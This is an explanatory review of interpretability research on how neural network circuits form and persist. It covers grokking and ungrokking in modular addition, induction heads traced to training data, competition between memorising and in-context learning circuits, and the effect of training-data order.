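How fast a circuit forms matters separately from how efficient it is. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used measured learning speeds to predict that grokking would stop for moduli above about 168. Grokking became less consistent as the modulus grew, but it still occurred in five cases above that point, at moduli 173, 181 and 191.

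### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

In the earlier example with one general weight g and 100 private weights s, gradient descent made g 100 times as large as each s. Minimising the sum of squares gives the same ratio. Taking a small amount δ from every private weight and adding it to g leaves every margin unchanged. With N examples, this reduces the sum of squares by about 2Nsδ and increases it by about 2gδ. The two effects cancel when

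g = N × s

For a margin of 5 and N = 100, private weights alone would need a sum of squares of 2,500, and the general weight alone would need 25. The best mixture, with g at about 4.95 and each s at about 0.05, needs 24.75.

So a general weight that dominates at the end of training fits both accounts. Because many examples share the weight, it receives more gradient, and it also replaces many separate weights, which is more efficient.

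Efficiency may favour the general circuit more strongly in deeper networks. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, the most efficient circuit produces all of the output if a circuit's output grows as the square of its weights or faster. If output grows more slowly, every circuit keeps a share. The partial accuracy in semi-grokking suggests that real networks can end up with a mixture of circuits.

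The general weight in this example needs no more resources than one private weight, so it needs less than the private weights combined once there are two examples. A circuit that does modular addition needs a large fixed amount of resources, so the two accounts can predict different outcomes. With 100 examples in the table of invented figures, the general circuit has 100 times the support of each memorising circuit but needs twice the resources of all of them together.

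### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues tested this disagreement by shrinking the dataset of networks that had already generalised. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until the networks relied on the general circuit, then continued training on a small subset. Once training had settled, they measured accuracy on other sums. The main runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten seeds each.

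On the smallest subsets, accuracy on other sums fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On subsets of intermediate size, accuracy on other sums settled between these extremes. The researchers call this effect ungrokking and predicted it before they looked for it. The general circuit was already strong, it still gave the right answer to every remaining example, and no new examples interfered with it, so the network should have kept it if support alone decided retention.

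Besides the change in accuracy, the estimated contribution of the general circuit relative to the memorising one rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. Ungrokking also appeared in many of nine further tasks, often with accuracy falling close to zero.

The efficiency theory also predicts that stronger weight decay will not change which circuit is more efficient, because it penalises both. When the researchers varied the strength of weight decay, accuracy dropped at almost the same subset size each time. The same was true of most of the other tasks. The theory applies only when there is some weight decay, but its strength should mainly affect how fast the network changes.

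However, the critical size also depended on the network's starting weights. Networks that had already generalised kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one trained from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. A general circuit may therefore survive on fewer examples than it needs to form. Part of the gap could come from unfinished training, since the researchers expected many of the networks trained from scratch to improve with longer training.

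### What Pope could reply

Pope could point out that shrinking the dataset also changes how often each example contributes. With 400 sums instead of 12,769, each sum makes up about 32 times as large a share of the average gradient. Memorising circuits therefore receive more reinforcement than before, while the general circuit's share stays the same because it still serves every example. But the general circuit still receives 400 contributions for every one that reaches a circuit with a single stored answer, so the change in frequency explains why its advantage narrows but not why it reverses.

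In most tasks, stronger weight decay hardly changed the subset size at which accuracy dropped. This is evidence against another possible reply, that the general circuit had too little support left to withstand weight decay. If that were the reason, the circuit should need more examples under stronger decay, and accuracy should drop at larger subset sizes.

The best reply in defence of the frequency hypothesis is that the memorising circuit may not consist of separate lookups. In Pope's own example, an attention head that stores two answers has twice the support of a head that stores one. If a network stores all 400 answers in shared weights, its memorising circuit has the same support as the general one, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which should last. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their networks memorise, so they could memorise this way. The result would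 then not count against the hypothesis, but something other than frequency would have to decide which circuit survives.

One could also count support per unit of weight. In the invented example, the general circuit serves D/400 examples per unit and the memorising circuits serve 1/2, so the two rates are equal at D = 200. This version predicts ungrokking, but it does so by considering how much weight each circuit uses, which is the main idea of the efficiency account.

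### The ratio of inferred to stated facts

In modular addition, a larger dataset always gives the general circuit more examples to serve and a greater efficiency advantage. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, separated the size of the dataset from its composition. They trained transformers on stated facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born, and on inferred facts that combine two stated ones, such as the year that person's wife was born. The main experiments used 2,000 invented entities with 20 stated facts each.

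With 7.2 inferred facts for every stated one, the network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, but by then it answered at most 9.2% of unseen inferred questions correctly. It approached perfect accuracy on them after about 50 times as many steps. With 18 inferred facts for every stated one, it reached 96.7% accuracy before it finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the delay measured in epochs stayed about the same.

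They explain this by counting what each circuit has to store. Before grokking, the network seemed to memorise the answer to each inferred question directly. Afterwards, its lower layers looked up the first fact and its upper layers looked up the second. If there are S stated facts and φ inferred facts for each of them, the two approaches store

memorising: (1 + φ) × S facts

general: at most 2 × S facts

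For φ = 7.2, the memorising circuit stores at least 4.1 times as many facts as the general one. A larger dataset with the same φ increases both totals by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Counting support per stored fact gives a similar answer. On average, each fact in the upper layers serves at least φ inferred facts in the training set, and this number also stays the same when only the number of entities grows. But the result is evidence against measuring support by the total number of examples that the whole general circuit serves, because that total grew with the dataset without shortening the delay.

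*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives approximate thresholds of 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast, and notes that they depend on the network's design.

The experiment does show that support matters for whether a circuit forms. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the stated facts out of all the inferred examples. The network learned these facts but never combined them, even after two million steps. No training example had required the upper layers to store them. When the researchers made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, the network slowly learned to combine these facts. The examples that stated a fact could then also train the weights that the second lookup needed.

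### Do memorising circuits fade because their updates are rare?

Varma and colleagues trained with full batches throughout, so each memorising circuit received as many updates as the general one, yet grokking and ungrokking still occurred. *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a replication, also used full batches in most runs. A general circuit can therefore take over without more frequent updates, although larger updates may still help it.

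Most experiments by Power and colleagues used minibatches of 512 examples, or half the training set if that was smaller. Some of their full-batch runs also generalised without weight decay when the training set covered a large part of the table. Adding noise helped, which fits Pope's expectation that randomness wears away memorising circuits. Power and colleagues suggested instead that noise may steer training towards solutions that still work after small changes to the weights.

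Even with minibatches, weights decayed little between exposures to the same example. With half of a 97-by-97 table as the training set, each example came up about once every nine steps. The usual settings gave a decay time constant of 1,000 steps, so an unused weight lost less than 1% of its size between exposures. In the main run on inferred facts, an epoch took about 610 steps and the time constant was 100,000, so the loss was again under 1%. Decay therefore can't have destroyed memorising circuits in these networks before their examples returned.

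Over longer periods, weight decay did determine how quickly networks generalised. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together. Addition took about 13,000 steps to generalise with a decay setting of 1, and 98,000 with a setting of 0.1. Measured in time constants of the weight decay, these delays are much closer, at about 13 and 10, and the settings in between took 8 to 9. We would expect this if decay gradually removes weight the network no longer needs.

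The networks without weight decay never generalised in that study, but they were trained for at most 250,000 steps. The best-known run by Power and colleagues also had no weight decay, and it generalised after about a million steps. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking takes longer without decay but still happens. They didn't test this, so something related to support could be responsible in those runs.

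### Memorising circuits that use the general one

General and memorising circuits don't always compete. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them wrong answers. A general circuit for addition can't produce those answers, so the network had to memorise them.

In this case generalisation came first. By step 4,000, the network answered even the mislabelled sums with almost perfect accuracy. It began memorising the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and by the end it reproduced them while still answering new sums correctly. The researchers focused on the first digit of each answer. When they read out intermediate predictions for the mislabelled sums, the third of four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the last layer, nearly every prediction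 was the memorised digit.

The network was therefore still doing the addition before it changed the result. Du and colleagues used a second task to test whether memorising depended on this kind of intermediate work. It asked about two linked relationships, such as the crush of someone's mentor. Removing the network's internal record of who the mentor was made the memorised wrong answers less likely, whereas a simple lookup from question to answer would not have needed that record.

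A mislabelled sum contradicts the general circuit's answer, but the network still uses part of that circuit to produce the memorised one. Training on the wrong label may therefore help maintain some of the weights that do correct addition. If so, counting only the correctly labelled examples can understate the general circuit's support, and training would tend to keep both circuits.

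## What happens when researchers change the training signal that one circuit receives?

Shrinking a dataset changes the training signal for every circuit in the network, so the ungrokking experiments couldn't isolate the effect of updates on a single circuit. Researchers can test this effect more directly by changing only the signal that one circuit receives. Most experiments of this kind involve induction heads, which language models use to continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

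### Induction heads

If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It can do this for almost any A and B, including nonsense strings, so it helps predict many different texts and has large support.

The usual arrangement needs attention heads in two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also carries a record that "Ms" came just before. At the second "Ms", the induction head in the later layer attends to the position with that record and copies "Okafor" to the output.

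### Tracing a head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much individual training samples contributed to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Their score for a sample z is

influence(z) = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

Here f measures how strongly the head promotes the token it should copy, and H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a small change in the training signal moves the weights. Both gradients are with respect to the head's weights only. The score is high if training on z would move those weights in a direction that improves copying. It measures support more finely than a count of examples because it also estimates the strength of each example's effect.

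The researchers scored all the samples from the period when the heads emerged, about 0.8 million to 1.2 million per model. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX code, and a string that just repeated "Aczg".

The researchers then retrained the models. Masking the gradients of the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) made the heads form later or more weakly, and inserting extra copies of influential samples made them form sooner. Masking or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The influential samples also had a larger effect than a stricter control group, which matched them on features such as repeated two- and three-token sequences.

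The signal that samples carry therefore matters more than their number. Masking a random 10% of the samples should remove about 10% of the signal for the head, but masking the most influential 10% can remove up to half.

With or without these changes, the heads eventually reached similar scores. They also kept developing when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples, which left about 50 of the 1,024 in each training step. Pythia's developers used Adam, which enlarges updates when gradients are consistently small, so the masking may have slowed the heads' development by much less than 95%. Even so, a circuit with this much support can evidently form from a small part of its usual data.

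These experiments test formation more than retention. The researchers changed the data while the heads were emerging, and the remaining samples kept training the heads. To test retention, they would have to mask the influential samples after a head had matured, then see whether it declined.

In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost much of their induction role after the data changed, while others became stronger. The largest fall in a head's score was 0.26, while scores in the 14-million-parameter model changed by at most about 0.1. A network may therefore keep a computation but change which heads perform it, as Pythia-1b did with subject-verb agreement.

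### Slowing one of two competing circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) changed the training signal that one of two competing circuits received. Their training data came from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Every chain had the same ten states but its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew K chains, then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those chains.

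The network can do this with a generalising circuit, which counts what followed the current state earlier in the same sequence. This circuit is a form of induction head that averages over all the matches, and it works for any chain. The network can also use a memorising circuit, which identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and retrieves that chain's table from the weights. This circuit memorises chains rather than individual sequences, so it can handle new sequences from the K training chains but not from other chains.

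Every training sequence can train the generalising circuit, however many chains (K) there are, but only one sequence in K comes from any particular chain. As K grows, memorisation gets slower, while the generalising circuit takes about as long to form. In the standard set-up, the generalising circuit formed only when there were more than about 94 chains. Close to this threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Across 64 runs with 94 chains, the network either formed the circuit fairly soon or had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

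To test whether a race between the two circuits sets this threshold, the researchers slowed the generalising circuit's learning. They cut the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. The generalising circuit needs this attention, but the simplest memorising circuit doesn't. The network still used the attention at full strength to make predictions, so the change directly affected only learning.

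The threshold roughly doubled, even though the researchers trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. With 150 chains, for example, the generalising circuit normally forms, but with the weaker gradient it usually did not, although it could still serve every training sequence and received more updates than before. This is strong evidence that the size of a circuit's training signal can decide whether it forms, even when its support is unchanged.

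A tenfold cut in the gradient only doubled the threshold, perhaps because the cut affected just one part of the generalising circuit. The matching step in the second layer still received its full gradient. The standard set-up also used AdamW, whose rescaling could have offset some of the cut.

In a second experiment, the researchers sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence. This raised the threshold about tenfold, to roughly 900 chains. This test is less clean, because the added information also gives the memorising circuit part of the answer. In separate checks, though, each change affected the speed of the intended circuit and had little effect on the other.

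### How an early lead starves the other circuit

Gibson and colleagues explain the race by treating the network's prediction as a mixture of the outputs of two circuits, a and b:

p = ϑ × pₐ + (1 − ϑ) × p_b

Here pₐ and p_b are the probabilities that the two circuits give to the correct next state, and the gate ϑ is the share of the prediction that comes from circuit a. The loss is −log p, so gradient descent changes ϑ in proportion to

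(pₐ − p_b) / p

The gate therefore shifts towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gate also scales how much each circuit learns, because it multiplies the gradient on circuit a's weights by ϑ and the gradient on circuit b's weights by 1 − ϑ.

Suppose the gate starts at 0.5 and circuit a develops slightly sooner. If the gate reaches 0.9, the same potential improvement in either circuit produces nine times as much gradient for a as for b. At 0.99, the ratio is 99 to 1. Circuit b might predict better if fully trained, but it may not receive enough gradient to develop fully. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome if the gate learns faster than the circuits do.

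In the gradient starvation described earlier, private weights lost their gradient because the general weight had removed most of the residual error. With a gate, the slower circuit can also lose most of its gradient while the network still makes large errors, because the circuit's output hardly affects the prediction.

The number of examples a circuit serves doesn't appear in the equation. Serving many examples can help a circuit take the lead by speeding up its learning, but so can a simpler computation or better starting weights. The equation also simplifies the transformer, which has no single gate that researchers can measure directly. The main evidence for the equation is that the threshold moved in the predicted direction in both experiments.

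### A general circuit that serves every example and still disappears

With more than about 94 chains, the generalising circuit prevailed at first. It serves every training sequence, while the stored table for any one chain would serve only one sequence in K, where K is the number of chains. Yet over a wide range of K, the network later replaced the generalising circuit with the memorising one, which should not happen if support decided retention.

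| Number of training chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises, and never forms the generalising circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms the generalising circuit, then switches to memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | Probably keeps the generalising circuit indefinitely |

The switch happens because memorising achieves a lower training loss. A sequence of 256 states visits each of the ten states about 26 times on average, so the generalising circuit can estimate the probabilities only roughly, and much less accurately near the start of the sequence. The memorising circuit needs only enough evidence to identify the chain, and can then use the precise probabilities it has stored.

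More updates can't fix this weakness in the generalising circuit, because it already makes about the best predictions possible without knowledge of the particular training chains. The remaining error therefore trains the memorising circuit. An early lead for the generalising circuit can slow the memorising circuit by reducing the latter's share of the gradient, but not to zero.

Weight decay was probably not the main cause of the switch. At the standard settings, it would shrink an unused weight by only about 10% over 100,000 steps. Parameter efficiency doesn't explain the switch either. In grokking, both kinds of circuit can fit the training data almost perfectly, so the amount of weight each needs can determine which one survives. Here, the memorising circuit fits the training data better.

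Pope could reply that the memorising circuit also has large support. It uses the same weights to recognise chains and retrieve their tables, and those weights help with every training sequence. Only the stored information about each chain has small support. But if both circuits help with every sequence, support can't explain why one replaces the other.

The frequency of each chain does affect how long the replacement takes. The delay between the appearance of the generalising circuit and the point where the network outperformed it grew roughly in proportion to

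1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, the delay is about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. The upper limit of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because researchers can't train a network forever to confirm that it never switches. A separate estimate of the limit, based on the falling share of chains that networks memorised, is about 5,000.

This upper limit seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and use. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the limit to about a tenth. A general circuit may therefore survive without a stronger training signal, because the competing memorising circuit runs out of capacity.

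### Transient in-context learning

The generalising circuit in these experiments performs in-context learning, meaning it uses information in the input to handle a task without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues had already found that this ability can fade in a network trained to label images of handwritten characters (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023).

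Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by an image for the network to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the last image, so the network could always copy the right label from the sequence. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights. To test which method it used, the researchers gave it sequences with new labels, where only copying from the context would work.

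In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and the network relied more on stored labels. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Making the network deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline.

Copying from the context worked for every training sequence, while the stored label for any one class helped with only one sequence in 1,600, because there were 1,600 equally common classes. The network still shifted towards using stored labels, so working on more sequences did not protect copying.

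How often each class appeared did affect how quickly in-context learning faded. The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images each and the other with 1,600 classes of 160 images each. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with more classes, possibly because each class appeared less often and took longer to memorise.

Moderately uneven class frequencies had a similar effect. When the frequency of a class was proportional to 1/rank, in-context learning peaked much later and faded slowly. When it was proportional to 1/rank², in-context learning never appeared, and the network used stored labels instead. A few very common classes made up most of the data in that case, so memorising their labels would quickly remove most of the loss.

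The researchers also found that a penalty on large weights, at least up to a certain strength, could reduce or perhaps prevent the decline of in-context learning. The stored labels seemed to fade instead. We would expect this if copying from the context needs less total weight than storing a label for every class. The penalty changes which method survives without changing how many examples either method can handle.

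### Which parts of the circuit survive?

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a smaller network as in-context learning disappeared. They used a two-layer transformer with only attention heads, 12,800 classes, and sequences of two labelled images followed by an image to classify.

The network learned in its weights which label belonged with each image, but it could use that knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence. It then found that label and copied it, even if the label was next to the wrong image. At the end of training, the network got 98.7% of such cases right, but its accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label was missing.

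Both methods used the same second-layer heads to find and copy a label, but the first layer changed. At first, heads there attended to the previous position, which linked each label to the image before it. Later they attended to their own position, so the second layer chose a label by its learned association with the image to be classified.

To check this, the researchers took networks saved at different points in training and replaced their second-layer weights with the final ones. This hardly changed the behaviour of networks saved after the initial phase of training, so their second layer was already doing nearly the same job as at the end. When the researchers instead held the first half of the network at its state from one point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing after that point.

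The two methods therefore helped each other as well as competing. In this set-up, in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the slower method developed at the same time, because the slower method helped build the second-layer heads that both needed.

The reverse happened in the Markov chain experiments, where the first layer kept attending to the previous state while the second layer changed from looking for matches to averaging over the whole sequence. In both cases, the part that lasted was useful to both the old method and the new one. This fits a version of the frequency hypothesis that applies to parts of circuits, since training on either method could maintain the shared part. But the shared part may also have lasted because nothing pushed it to change, and neither study distinguished between these explanations.

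In the main experiment by Singh and colleagues, the network had to match different images from the same class. When the researchers instead made the image in the context identical to the one to be classified, the stored associations lost their long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted.

Copying from the context could serve every training sequence in both versions of the task, so a difference in support can't explain why copying lasted in only one. Changing the images also changed what the first layer had to compute, so this intervention is less specific than reducing one circuit's gradient. But it tests retention more directly than the Pythia experiments, because in-context learning formed in both versions and disappeared in only one.

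### Training a circuit early

A circuit that forms sooner could have lasting effects even if it doesn't end up any stronger. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the order of the training data. They trained two language models with about 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One model started with 1.2 billion tokens chosen to train the circuit that finds and copies earlier patterns. The other received those tokens at other points in training.

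The first model finished with a perplexity of 12.503 on unseen text, compared with 12.558 for the second. It had reached the second model's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens. The final difference is about 0.4% and comes from one run with each order, so chance could explain some of it. But the first model did better on every test between 75 billion and 100 billion tokens, and on all six kinds of text at the end. In three pairs of shorter runs with different starting weights, the early data also improved perplexity by 1.0% to 1.6% after 3 billion tokens.

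Both models saw every example the same number of times, so the total number of exposures can't explain the difference. Better retention of the original circuit doesn't seem to explain it either. The heads that were best at matching early in training were not the best at the end. When the researchers followed a fixed set of heads instead, the first model's early advantage in matching had disappeared by the end.

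The lasting benefit may have come from what the model learned while the circuit was ahead. A separate experiment with 350-million-parameter models is consistent with this. The researchers trained two models on the same text in different orders, with the circuit-training data coming early for only one of them. They then taught both models the same set of facts, and the model with the early circuit training learned them better.
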